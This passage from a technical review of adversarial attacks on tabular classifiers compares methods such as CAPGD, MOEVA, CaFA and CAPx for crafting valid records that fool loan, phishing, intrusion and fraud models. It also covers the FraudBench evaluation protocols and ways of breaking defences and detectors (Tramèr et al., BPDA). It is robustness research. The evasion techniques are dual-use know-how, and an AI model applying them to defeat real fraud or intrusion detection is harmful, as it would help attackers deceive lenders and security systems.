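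Simonetto and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see what each contributes. The table gives the remaining robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. TabTransformer and TabNet are neural networks that use attention and are designed for tables. LCLD is the Lending Club data, URL is the phishing data, and WiDS contains records of intensive-care patients.

| Data and model | Full CAPGD | No step halving | No repair | No random start | No start from the original |
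|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 27.1 | 44.4 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| LCLD, TabNet | 6.3 | 7.3 | 30.4 | 10.8 | 33.1 |
| URL, TabNet | 19.3 | 34.4 | 19.2 | 29.7 | 27.6 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 10.2 | 42.3 | 10.1 | 17.5 | 20.7 |

The repair step matters a great deal on the loan data and not at all on the other two datasets. The phishing rules are mostly inequalities and "if" conditions, so a repair that only enforces equations can fix little there, and the attack depends on the penalties.

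Simonetto and colleagues also compared CAPGD with CPGD and with LowProFool, an older gradient attack on tabular data. CAPGD succeeded on all 132 records where CPGD succeeded and all 3 where LowProFool did, as well as on 6,597 where both of the others failed.

Part of this gap comes from the way CPGD was set up. Its published schedule starts the step size at ε/10 and cuts it tenfold at fixed intervals, which in a run of ten iterations means after every iteration. If the gradient has length 1, the steps add up to about 0.11ε, or a ninth of the budget. The 1,000-iteration runs in 2021 did not have this limit, but CPGD still succeeded on fewer than one loan in ten.

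CAPGD's own weakness is that its gradient treats the instalment as a separate input from the amount. Suppose both fields are scaled by their ranges in the data, 39,000 dollars for the amount and 1,600 for the instalment, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit the amount falls and by 3 for each unit the instalment rises. The gradient step lowers the amount and raises the instalment. The repair then makes the instalment fall by 0.81 units for every unit the amount fell, so the loss changes by 1 − 2.43 = −1.43, when the attack is meant to raise it. If CAPGD differentiated through the instalment formula, the gradient step would raise the amount instead, which increases the loss.

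### Why a repair can break the budget

CPGD repairs a record and then projects it into the budget, while CAPGD does these steps in the opposite order. In either order, the second step can undo part of the first.

With the same scaling, lowering the loan by 500 dollars uses 0.0128 of an ℓ2 budget. If ε is 0.013, the projection leaves the amount at 9,500. The repair then lowers the instalment by 16.61 dollars, or 0.0104 of its range, and the total distance becomes

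$$\sqrt{0.0128^2 + 0.0104^2} = 0.0165.$$

The record is now consistent but outside the budget.

Projecting last keeps the record inside the budget but can break the equation. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, clipping brings the amount back to 9,610 and the instalment to 316.14, but the correct instalment on 9,610 is 319.19. An ℓ2 projection would preserve the equation here, because it shrinks both changes by the same factor and the instalment is proportional to the amount. It would break most nonlinear relations.

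One remedy is to shrink the attacker's own change until the repaired record fits. In the ℓ2 example, the applicant could reduce the requested amount by 394 dollars instead of 500.

Other attacks define the budget differently. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, attacks language models that classify network traffic. The attack changes the fields the attacker controls by at most ε, then recomputes the totals, means and rates that depend on them. Li notes that ε limits only the direct changes, so the recomputed fields can change by more than ε, and calls this a modelling choice.

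The excess can be large for rates. Suppose a connection sends 10 packets in 1,000 microseconds, and the attacker shortens it to 500 microseconds. If durations in the data range up to 100 seconds, the duration changes by 0.000005 on the normalised scale. The rate doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 packets a second. If rates range up to a million packets a second, the normalised rate changes by 0.01, which is 2,000 times as much.

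Limiting only the attacker's edits to ε describes a different threat model from limiting the total change to the record, including the repair. A record that lies outside ε after the repair therefore does not disprove a claim of robustness within ε. Limiting only the edits can still make sense, just as it makes sense to count an action once rather than count every column that changes with it.

When CAPGD runs as part of the Constrained Adaptive Attack, a final check measures the distance after the repair and rejects any record over the budget. No over-budget record therefore counts as a success, but CAPGD may miss a smaller change that would have worked.

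### Changing dependent fields together

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) accounts for the dependencies between features in each update. It groups related features into families. In each iteration, it picks the feature with the largest gradient and updates that feature's whole family. If the new values break a rule, it adjusts them until they satisfy the constraints. In the loan data, the amount and the instalment would form a family, so lowering one would lower the other in the same iteration.

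This keeps the record consistent throughout the run, but someone has to write the families and their update rules for each domain. According to Simonetto and colleagues, the published code is too closely tied to botnet traffic to be reused elsewhere.

A more recent attack on intrusion detection shows what this work involves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from traffic records with 76 features. They let the attacker change five of them: the number of packets in each direction, the number of bytes in each direction and the duration. They recompute eight others, using formulas that they had to work out themselves because the dataset's documentation gives none. For example,

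$$\text{average packet size} = \frac{\text{bytes forward} + \text{bytes backward}}{\text{packets forward} + \text{packets backward}}.$$

The program has to update the forward and backward packet rates before the total packet rate, which is their sum. The remaining 63 features stay fixed. If any of them also depends on the packet counts, its value will be wrong after the attack, and an impossible record will get through because a rule is missing.

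### Attacking first and projecting afterwards

CaFA, the system of Ben-Tov and colleagues, handles types and ranges during the attack but leaves relations between features until the end.

Its first stage, TabPGD, changes each numeric field in steps proportional to the field's range. Each step is a hundredth of the field's budget, so a loan amount that can change by up to 1,300 dollars moves 13 dollars at a time. After each step, the attack rounds whole-number fields and clips every field to its range and budget. For a categorical field, it adds up the gradients from all the iterations so far and selects the value with the largest total, so the field always holds exactly one category. The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the record.

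An optional second stage reduces the number of changed fields. After a successful run, it scores each feature i by

$$\frac{g_i\,\delta_i}{R_i},$$

where gᵢ is the gradient, δᵢ the change and Rᵢ the range. It returns the feature with the lowest score to its original value, freezes it there and runs TabPGD again. This continues until the attack stops improving or reaches its limit of 30 rounds. In the experiments, it cut the number of changed features by up to half.

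The last stage passes the record to Z3, a solver that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic rules. CaFA holds most features at their attacked values and lets the solver change the rest, starting with the features that the rules restrict least. It uses a binary search to look for the smallest number of features that the solver must be allowed to change.

The solver can repair the loan with an amount of 9,500 and an instalment of 332.14 by changing either field to satisfy the instalment formula. If CaFA frees the instalment, the solver sets it to 315.54 and the amount stays at 9,500. If CaFA frees the amount, the solver restores it to 10,000, which undoes the attack. The solver has no access to the model, so it cannot select the repair that preserves the misclassification. Freeing few features helps limit how much of the attack the repair undoes.

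In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tried something similar by running plain PGD and passing the results to Gurobi, an optimisation program. On the loan data, Gurobi found a valid record within the budget for 2.43% of the requests, and the network classified all of these records correctly. Plain PGD had changed so many fields that Gurobi had to undo the attack to satisfy the rules.

CaFA's records are much closer to valid before the solver runs. On the phishing data, with rules learned by Valiant's algorithm, the solver raised the share of records that were both misclassified and valid from 77.7% to 87.6%. With mined denial constraints, CaFA produced such records at a higher rate than CPGD and MOEVA, the evolutionary attack of Simonetto and colleagues, on all three datasets that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested. CaFA was also about as fast as PGD.

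That comparison is hard to generalise. Each attack used the settings that gave it the most valid successes, so the attacks had different perturbation budgets. A record counted as valid if it satisfied the mined rules, which are known to accept some impossible records. When none of the attacks had access to the mined rules, MOEVA did better than CaFA against TabNet on two of the three datasets.

### Evolving a population of records

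MOEVA, short for multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack, comes from the same 2021 work as CPGD. It needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients. It also avoids adding the loss and the penalties together, so nobody has to decide how many dollars of instalment error are worth one point of probability. For each altered record it computes three numbers and tries to reduce all of them:

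- **The probability of the original class.** For a rejected loan, this is the probability of rejection, which has to fall below the model's threshold.
- **The distance from the original record.** This has to be no more than ε.
- **The total penalty.** This has to be zero.

The attack starts with a population of copies of the original record. Simonetto and colleagues found this worked better than starting with random records, since the original already satisfies every rule. Each generation then goes through three stages.

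The first is crossover, in which the program combines two parent records into a new one. It cuts the list of features at two points, then takes the middle part from one parent and the rest from the other. Features next to each other tend to come from the same parent, so relations between them often still hold.

Mutation then randomly changes the mutable features. The changes obey single-field rules, such as bounds, but can break relations between fields.

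The last stage is selection. One record dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. Suppose three versions of a loan application have these scores:

| Version | Probability of rejection | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

A dominates C because C is worse in every respect. But A doesn't dominate B, because B has a lower probability of rejection, and B doesn't dominate A, because A is closer to the original and breaks no rule. The program keeps the records that no other record dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on until the population is full. If it has to choose within a group, it picks a varied selection. Here it would keep A and B ahead of C. Neither is a successful attack yet, but a later generation might include a record that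 combines B's lower probability of rejection with A's validity.

The variety helps the search get past obstacles that stop a gradient attack. A population can keep a slightly invalid record for several generations while mutation repairs it. CPGD moves one record in one direction at a time, so it stalls when the gradients of many penalties point different ways. With 100 generations, MOEVA found a valid adversarial record for 97.48% of the rejected loans, compared with 9.85% for CPGD on the same loans.

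Equations are still hard for a random search to satisfy. A mutation that lowers the loan amount is very unlikely to also change the instalment to exactly the right value. Unless the rule allows some tolerance or the program computes the instalment, most changes to the amount will carry a penalty, and the search will do better by changing fields that appear in no equation.

MOEVA also takes much more computation than CAPGD. In the 2024 experiments, it created 100 new records in each of 100 generations, so it needed about 10,000 model evaluations for a single loan, while CAPGD needs only a few dozen gradient calculations.

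### Running the cheap attack first

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines CAPGD and MOEVA. It first sets aside the records that the model already misclassifies. It then runs CAPGD on the rest and checks whether each result satisfies the constraints, is misclassified, and is within the budget. It runs MOEVA only on the records for which CAPGD's result fails any of these conditions.

The order affects the amount of computation but not the final score, since CAA counts a record as broken if either attack succeeds. Running both attacks helps because each breaks records that the other misses. Simonetto and colleagues counted 477 records that only CAPGD could break and 953 that only MOEVA could. A third attack, BF*, which searches a graph of possible edits, added just 5 and was far slower.

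They tested CAA on four datasets and five neural-network architectures: TabTransformer, TabNet, VIME, RLN (which learns a separate amount of regularisation for each weight) and STG (which learns which features to ignore). The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 throughout. They attacked only the class whose prediction an attacker would want to change, such as phishing pages, rejected loans or, in WiDS, patients who did not survive. The table shows some of the results on undefended models, with accuracies in per cent.

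| Data and model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Time: CAPGD | Time: MOEVA | Time: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 1 s | 75 s | 17 s |
| URL, VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 2 s | 70 s | 51 s |
| URL, STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 2 s | 90 s | 73 s |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 5 s | 124 s | 83 s |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1 s | 50 s | 10 s |
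| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 1 s | 49 s | 13 s |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 3 s | 60 s | 57 s |
| WiDS, TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 3 s | 65 s | 49 s |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 5 s | 77 s | 25 s |
| WiDS, STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 3 s | 64 s | 59 s |

Neither component is consistently stronger. On the loan data, CAPGD reduces VIME's accuracy to 2.6% and MOEVA reduces it only to 24.1%, but MOEVA does much better than CAPGD against TabTransformer. An evaluator who ran only one attack could therefore rank the architectures wrongly, since TabTransformer looks weaker than VIME under MOEVA and far stronger under CAPGD.

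CAA saves time when CAPGD succeeds on most of the records. Against RLN on the loan data, CAA took a fifth as long as MOEVA. When CAPGD succeeded on few records, as it did against STG, CAA took nearly as long as MOEVA. On the fourth dataset, the botnet traffic, CAPGD succeeded on none and CAA was slightly slower than MOEVA.

STG has the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets in the table, but results at larger budgets cast doubt on its figures. On the loan data, STG's robust accuracy under CAA was 53.6% at ε = 0.5, 38.5% at ε = 1 and 48.9% at ε = 5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every record within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. The attack at ε = 5 must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least a tenth of the records. CAPGD's first step grows with ε, so ten iterations may be too few for it to converge when the budget is very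 large.

The budget of 0.5 lets a single numeric field, scaled between 0 and 1, move by half its range, which for the loan amount could be 19,500 dollars. Switching a category changes two one-hot columns by 1 each, a distance of √2, or 1.41. Switching the term between 36 and 60 months is a distance of 1. The 2021 experiments counted every one-hot column separately in the distance. If the 2024 experiments did the same, the attacker could ask for a very different amount but could not change the loan's purpose or its term. The loan results would then give little evidence of how the model handles an applicant who edits those two fields, which are among the easiest to edit.

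### Models made of decision trees

Many lenders and fraud teams use random forests or boosted trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree compares fields with thresholds, so its output stays the same until some field crosses one. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CPGD, CAPGD, FENCE and TabPGD can't use it to choose how to change a record.

MOEVA still works on random forests because it needs only the model's output probabilities. Simonetto and colleagues used it to find valid adversarial records for 41.51% of the rejected loans, 39.30% of the malware files and 31.89% of the phishing pages. An older forest attack, which ignored the constraints, succeeded for 0%, 0% and 8.50% respectively. Running CAA on a forest amounts to running MOEVA alone.

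With the same budget and number of generations, MOEVA succeeded on 97.48% of the loans against the neural network, far more than against the forest. The forest may be harder to fool, or it may only be harder to search, because the flat regions that stop a gradient attack also hinder MOEVA's search. If small changes leave the probability exactly the same, selection cannot favour the ones in a useful direction. For trees, an exact solver can sometimes determine which explanation is right.

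CaFA is designed for neural networks, but its first stage can work on other models with gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* applies this stage to kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to the training records. A kernel machine's output changes smoothly with the input, so it has a gradient that the attack can follow.

### Newer attacks

The main alternative to CPGD's fixed penalties since 2024 is the attack of Nishad and colleagues, published in October 2025. Their CAPx looks for the smallest change that satisfies the rules and fools the model. It treats the misclassification as one more constraint. Each constraint has a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, and also a multiplier, λ, which grows for as long as the violation lasts:

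$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \rho \times \text{violation},$$

where ρ is the weight of the squared penalty. Mathematicians call this an augmented Lagrangian.

The multiplier compensates for the way squared penalties fade as the record approaches validity. An instalment error of 10 dollars gives a squared penalty of 100, but an error of 10 cents gives only 0.01, so the attack may leave the small error in place. With a multiplier, the penalty on even a small error grows with each iteration that the error persists. The attack can then enforce the rule without an enormous ρ, which would outweigh the other terms in the objective.

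Nishad and colleagues compared CAPx with MOEVA on five datasets, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.4. With 300 iterations and a population of 64 for MOEVA, CAPx had the higher success rate on all five. CAPx succeeded on 45.2% of the loan records and MOEVA on 19.4%, while on a network-intrusion dataset the rates were 83.8% and 63.4%. With 625 iterations and a population of 640, MOEVA succeeded on 69.4% of the loan records and CAPx on 56.6%, and the two were within about one percentage point of each other on the other four datasets. Each MOEVA iteration on the loan data took about six times as long with the larger settings.

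The comparison therefore favours CAPx when computing time is short and MOEVA when it is plentiful, at least on loans. Neither Nishad and colleagues nor Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CAPGD or CAA, so their results don't show that CAPx is stronger than CAA, and they show CaFA ahead of only CPGD and MOEVA. CAPGD does so much better than CPGD that a newer gradient attack could beat CPGD and still lose to CAPGD. Ranking these attacks would require running them on the same models, with the same rules and budgets, and measuring every distance after the last repair.

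## Enforcing constraints during the attack or filtering afterwards

An evaluator can handle feature constraints in three ways. The simplest is to ignore them and count every misclassified record, including those that could not exist. The second is to run the same attack and then discard any result that breaks a constraint. The third is to enforce the constraints during the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues count 19 studies that do this with projections, solvers or penalty terms, 14 of which use projections.

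Filtering requires no change to the attack, and every example it keeps is feasible, but it can overstate the model's robustness. If PGD lowers a loan's amount but gets the instalment wrong, the filter discards the record, and the loan counts as having withstood the attack. The same amount with the correct instalment might also fool the model, but the attack never tried it.

The losses grow quickly with the number of rules. If an altered record has an even chance of satisfying each of ten independent rules, only about one in a thousand will satisfy them all. The chance of satisfying an equation such as the instalment formula is far lower than even.

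### The same attack under four protocols

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench, published in August 2026, to measure how much this choice matters. They evaluate each model under several protocols that share the data split, preprocessing, perturbation budget and random seeds:

- **A, unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules, and all of its output counts.
- **B, filtered:** a checker takes the output of A and keeps only the valid records.
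- **C1, projected:** the program repairs the record after every step. For loans, it overwrites the instalment with the value from the formula. For card transactions, it sets the largest column of each one-hot code to 1 and the others to 0.
- **C2, projected and masked:** the program does the same repairs, but also blocks any change to fields that the attacker can't edit.

The table gives results for CAPGD against an undefended neural network, with ten iterations and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. LCLD is the Lending Club data, IEEE-CIS contains online card transactions, and Sparkov contains simulated ones. A "valid flip" is a record that satisfies all the rules and changes the model's prediction. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. All figures are averages over three seeds.

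| Data | Protocol | Valid flips | Valid share of records | PR-AUC | PR-AUC with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | A | 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.105 | 0.308 |
| LCLD | B | 3.7 | 99.8% | 0.306 | 0.308 |
| LCLD | C1 | 2,071.0 | 77.6% | 0.105 | 0.308 |
| LCLD | C2 | 2,832.3 | 100% | 0.105 | 0.308 |
| IEEE-CIS | A | 0.0 | 0% | 0.075 | 0.433 |
| IEEE-CIS | B | 0.0 | 100% | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| IEEE-CIS | C1 | 93.7 | 45.3% | 0.079 | 0.433 |
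| IEEE-CIS | C2 | 4.3 | 100% | 0.412 | 0.433 |
| Sparkov | A | 0.0 | 0% | 0.005 | 0.626 |
| Sparkov | B | 0.0 | 100% | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| Sparkov | C1 | 17.0 | 100% | 0.440 | 0.626 |
| Sparkov | C2 | 13.0 | 100% | 0.501 | 0.626 |

On the loan data, enforcing the rules and freezing the lender's fields produces more than 700 times as many valid flips as filtering. Most of that gain comes from repairing one equation, the instalment formula. A fourth dataset, whose features are anonymised, serves as a control. Nobody can write meaningful rules for those features, and protocols A and B give identical results.

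The loan counts include flips in either direction, so some may be good loans that the model now rejects. The program also checks the budget before it repairs each record, so some repaired records may exceed the budget.

### Why freezing fields helps on loans and hurts on card transactions

On the loan data, the attack does better when the attacker controls fewer fields, because freezing fields stops it from making flips invalid. The total number of flips, valid or not, barely changes. Under C1, 2,071 flips were valid, which was 73.2% of the total, so the total was about 2,071 / 0.732 ≈ 2,830. Under C2, which freezes some fields, there were 2,832 flips, all of them valid.

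C1 repairs the instalment, but the attack can still violate other rules, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open credit accounts than total accounts. Both numbers come from a credit bureau, so a mask that only allows changes to fields borrowers control freezes them, and the attack can't break the rule. The mask didn't weaken the attack, presumably because the network relies heavily enough on the fields that borrowers do control.

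On IEEE-CIS, 47.4% of the flips under C1 were valid, or about 198 flips. Freezing the fields that the fraudster cannot edit under the benchmark's threat model made every record valid but cut the number of valid flips to 4.3. Most of the successful attacks had depended on changing those fields.

That protection depends on how accurately the mask reflects which fields an attacker can change. Zeng and colleagues call their mask conservative. Some of the fields are opaque internal features, so deciding who controls them takes some guesswork. If a fraudster can influence a field that the mask freezes, the count of 4.3 is too low.

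The budget also restricts the attacker. With ε at 0.1, no other one-hot column can exceed the original one, so the repair undoes every attempted change of category. The Sparkov counts of 17.0 and 13.0 therefore come from an attacker who can't change any category, although a real fraudster could buy a different kind of goods.

### What a filtered score measures

Zeng and colleagues warn against comparing the filtered loan score with the others as a measure of robustness, because the filter removes invalid records before scoring. The filtered score of 0.306 is almost the same as the score of 0.308 with no attack, which could mislead readers into thinking the attack is harmless.

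On IEEE-CIS, none of the altered records were valid, so removing the invalid ones should leave nothing to score. Yet the filtered score is 0.433, exactly the score on unaltered data, and the same thing happens on Sparkov. The most likely explanation is that the program restores the original record whenever the altered one is invalid. If so, the filtered score is little more than the score on unaltered data.

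The scores for A and C1 have the opposite fault, since they include invalid records. On IEEE-CIS, more than half of the records behind the C1 score of 0.079 are impossible, so the score is not good evidence of a collapse. The C2 score of 0.412 covers only valid records and is close to the clean score.

On the loan data, A, C1 and C2 all have a PR-AUC of 0.105. That is about the lowest possible value when a fifth of the loans are bad, because the model ranks nearly every good loan as riskier than nearly every bad one. The score can barely fall further, so it can't be used to distinguish an attack with 3.7 valid flips from one with 2,832.3. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting the counts and the scores together.

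The protocol can also change which model looks best. To compare different types of model, they used Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores. They ran it on the neural network, on XGBoost (boosted decision trees) and on an ensemble that averages these two with a logistic regression. The table gives PR-AUC, with the best model under each protocol in bold.

| Data | Protocol | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
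|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | A | **0.109** | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS | B | 0.432 | **0.548** | 0.516 |
| LCLD | A | 0.121 | **0.179** | 0.139 |
| LCLD | B | 0.305 | 0.360 | **0.367** |

On IEEE-CIS, the order of the models reverses completely. On the loan data, the ensemble replaces XGBoost in first place, even though Square Attack flipped about 2,836 of the ensemble's predictions and only 290 of XGBoost's. A ranks the models partly on impossible records, and if filtered scores are mostly clean scores, B ranks them by how well they do without an attacker. A bank can't use either ranking to find the model most resistant to valid attacks, and Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with the rules enforced.

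Giving invalid records less weight, instead of discarding them, leads to the same difficulty. AURORA, the evaluation tool that Silva and colleagues presented in November 2026, rates a model from 0 to 100 by subtracting the average of three measures of attack success. It first reduces two of these measures if the altered records are unrealistic. The unconstrained HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of predictions, but the reduction lowers this to 0.12%.

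The same network-traffic model scored 83 against the unconstrained attacks and 65 against attacks that respected the data types. When only the most effective attacks counted, the scores were 73 and 13. Silva and colleagues point out that a user who chose the wrong attacks could mistake this model for a robust one. Part of the gap arises because only the constrained set included A2PM, an attack suited to tabular data. Without A2PM, their formula gives a worst-case score of about 56 instead of 13, still well below 73.

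An impossible record should count for almost nothing as evidence that a defence is weak. But when nearly all the records are impossible, the test provides very little evidence about the defence, and the formula gives it a high score because of that lack of evidence.

### Do constraints protect a model?

Adding feature constraints can't lower a model's true robust accuracy, because an attacker who ignored them could already use every feasible record within the budget. The dispute is about how much they raise it.

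In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues argued that constrained domains are inherently more robust, and that the gain is substantial. They ran PGD on a network-intrusion dataset with 11 features and a phishing dataset with 10, then checked the altered records against rules learned by Valiant's algorithm. Up to 82% of them broke the rules. Rules learned from the training data rejected only 1.7% of genuine test records in the network-intrusion dataset and 0.45% in the phishing dataset. They then used a solver to try to repair the altered records to fit the rules. On the phishing data, this restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

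The 82% figure is good evidence that PGD ignores feature constraints, but it provides no evidence about attackers who know the constraints and work within them.

The 34% figure depends on the repair. The solver could change at most a fifth of the features (two out of ten), while PGD tends to change many. About 40% of PGD's phishing records remained invalid, and Sheatsley and colleagues counted these as correctly classified. This scoring is valid for an upper bound on robustness, but it counts every failure of the solver as a correct classification by the model. According to figures Ben-Tov and colleagues cite from the 2021 experiments, the other 60% satisfied the rules and the model misclassified all of them. If so, all of the model's remaining accuracy in that run came from records the solver could not repair. In shorter runs the solver usually succeeded, but many of the repaired records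 no longer fooled the model.

A second attack in the same study supports this reading. It changes one feature at a time, and the solver could repair nearly all of its results.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the claim more directly by changing the attack while keeping the same phishing data and type of learned rules. Their reimplementation of the 2021 PGD attack produced valid, misclassified records in 32.4% of cases. PGD with better settings reached 67.1%, and CaFA reached 87.6%. The rules alone cannot explain these differences. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because CaFA's solver can change up to half of the features. Rules of this type also accept many impossible records, so the 87.6% figure does not measure how many real phishing pages would get through.

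Sheatsley and colleagues left the repair until the end because, when they enforced the rules at every step in preliminary experiments, the attack in some cases got stuck on what they call "archipelagos", small islands of valid records. To get from SSH over TCP to NTP over UDP, for example, an attack has to change two fields, and changing either one first produces an invalid record. The attack must either change both fields together or be allowed to pass through an invalid record on the way, as MOEVA's population can.

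The earlier study by Sheatsley and colleagues, from 2020, used the first of these solutions. When the attack picks a service that needs TCP, the program switches the protocol to TCP and clears any fields that TCP doesn't allow. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on two network-intrusion datasets, and about 50% when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features. The study concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust, but the same lead author reported the opposite a year later.

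The two studies differ in their rules as well as in the timing of the repair. The 2020 rules only link each feature to a protocol, while the 2021 rules run to thousands of clauses. The 2020 success rate is also a poor measure of how many attacks would still work. Nearly all the altered records in one experiment switched the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and an attack on a web server would probably not work after that change.

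Simonetto and colleagues provided the clearest test in 2021 by running several attacks on the same networks with the same hand-written rules and budgets. The table gives the percentage of records for which each attack found a feasible example that the network misclassified.

| Attack | Loans | Botnet traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver | 0 | 0 |
| CPGD | 9.85 | 0 |
| MOEVA | 97.48 | 100 |

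An evaluator who filtered PGD's output would have found no weakness in either network. MOEVA's results show that adversarial examples satisfying the constraints still existed, but PGD could not find them.

CPGD enforces the constraints throughout its run but never succeeded on the botnet data, so enforcing constraints is not enough if the search is weak. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this failure to conflicting penalties from the dataset's 360 relations between features. MOEVA succeeded on 12.92% of the botnet records after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and all of them after 1,000. Constraints can therefore make an attack require much more computation, which may deter some attackers, even if every record remains vulnerable.

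The botnet budget was an ℓ2 distance of 4, large enough for 16 features to cross their entire range. But Simonetto and colleagues report similar results for budgets from 0.5 to 8, so the size of the budget doesn't explain MOEVA's success. Their experiment doesn't show whether a botnet operator could generate the traffic these records describe.

MOEVA succeeded on only 5.41% of the records when it attacked a random forest trained on the botnet data, again with 1,000 generations and a budget of 4. As on the loan data, the forest may be harder to fool or only harder to search. The same rules applied to both models, so the rules alone can't explain the difference.

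## Aiming the attack at a particular defence

The attacks described so far account for the feature constraints but not the defence. CAPGD and MOEVA run the same way whether the lender has added a detector, random noise or nothing. To test a defence properly, an evaluator has to study it and design the attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues give the fullest account of how to do this. For each of the thirteen defences they broke, they describe the whole process, including failed attempts. The techniques that worked were all already well known, but no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences.

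### From reading the code to a working attack

Their work on each defence follows roughly the same course:

1. Read the paper, then the code. The attack has to beat what the program computes, which may differ from the theory behind it.
2. Find the part that does the work. A defence may combine several networks, scores and filters, of which only one or two affect the outcome much.
3. Guess why that part would fail. The designers' own results often contain a clue, such as an attack that fails on some inputs even with no limit on the size of the change.
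4. Choose a loss whose maximum means success.
5. Optimise that loss, starting with plain gradient descent.
6. Look at the inputs on which the attack failed, revise the guess or the loss, and try again.

Tramèr and colleagues also list seven themes that recur across the thirteen cases:

- Keep the attack simple. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own, and it is easier to work out why a simple attack fails.
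- Attack the whole defence if it has gradients throughout, including any preprocessing.
- In a complicated defence, identify the important parts and target those.
- Change the objective if that makes the problem easier. Aiming for one particular wrong class can be easier than just moving away from the right one.
- Use a consistent loss, meaning one that rises only as the attack gets closer to success. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can end on an input that fails.
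- Try different ways of optimising the loss. Attacks that use only the model's scores or decisions sometimes work where gradients don't.
- If the defence includes adversarial training, generate the training examples with an attack strong enough to beat the defence.

A 2019 defence by Verma and Swami illustrates the advice to target the important parts. It combines many networks, each of which makes a different yes-or-no classification of an image. Each class has its own pattern of outputs, and the defence chooses the class whose pattern is closest to what the networks produce. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. Their attack must have been failing, because a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, which no classifier could recognise.

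Tramèr and colleagues found the likely reason in the code. Each network's output went through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then through a chain of logarithms and exponentials. For large values, a computer rounds the sigmoid to exactly 1, and its gradient disappears. They removed the sigmoid and a logarithm from the copy they attacked and used a loss based on the gap between class scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. When they then aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, accuracy fell below 5%, so using many networks, the basis of the defence, gave almost no protection.

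A detector that Roth and colleagues published in the same year illustrates the advice to change the objective. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the noise shifts the class scores too far towards another class. This catches attacks that make the smallest possible change, because they stop right beside the decision boundary, where a little noise alters the answer. PGD makes the model far more confident than it is about ordinary images, which the detector's statistic also detects. Roth and colleagues reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

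Tramèr and colleagues stopped trying to maximise the model's error. They picked a genuine image x_t from another class and looked for an altered image x′ with the same class scores z:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2 .$$

If an image has ordinary scores, the classifier's confidence in it is not unusually high, and the image is not unusually close to the decision boundary. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial images. It caught none when the attack also averaged the new objective over the noise. The detector's designers had also tried averaging over the noise, but they used PGD's usual loss, so the classifier's confidence in their examples was still abnormal.

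### Restoring the gradient

Many defences process the input before the model sees it, and some of these steps have no useful gradient. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let g be the preprocessing step and f the model. The attack computes f(g(x)) exactly, but when it works backwards to find the gradient, it replaces g with something smooth. If g leaves its input nearly unchanged, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which gives

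$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

The attack takes the model's gradient at the processed record and applies it to the unprocessed one.

For the lender who rounds loan amounts to the nearest thousand, BPDA takes the model's gradient at the rounded amount. A request for 9,600 reaches the model as 10,000. If the gradient there shows that a smaller loan would help, the attack lowers the request to 9,550, then 9,500, then 9,450. The model then receives 9,000, and the decision may change.

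If g changes its input a great deal, the attack needs a smooth function s that behaves like g. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx J_s(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)},$$

where J_s is the matrix of slopes of s. The forward computation must still use the real g. Otherwise the attack would optimise the model's answer for a loan of 9,550, an input that the model never receives. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing g in both directions was either useless or many times less effective. Because each step is only approximately right, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

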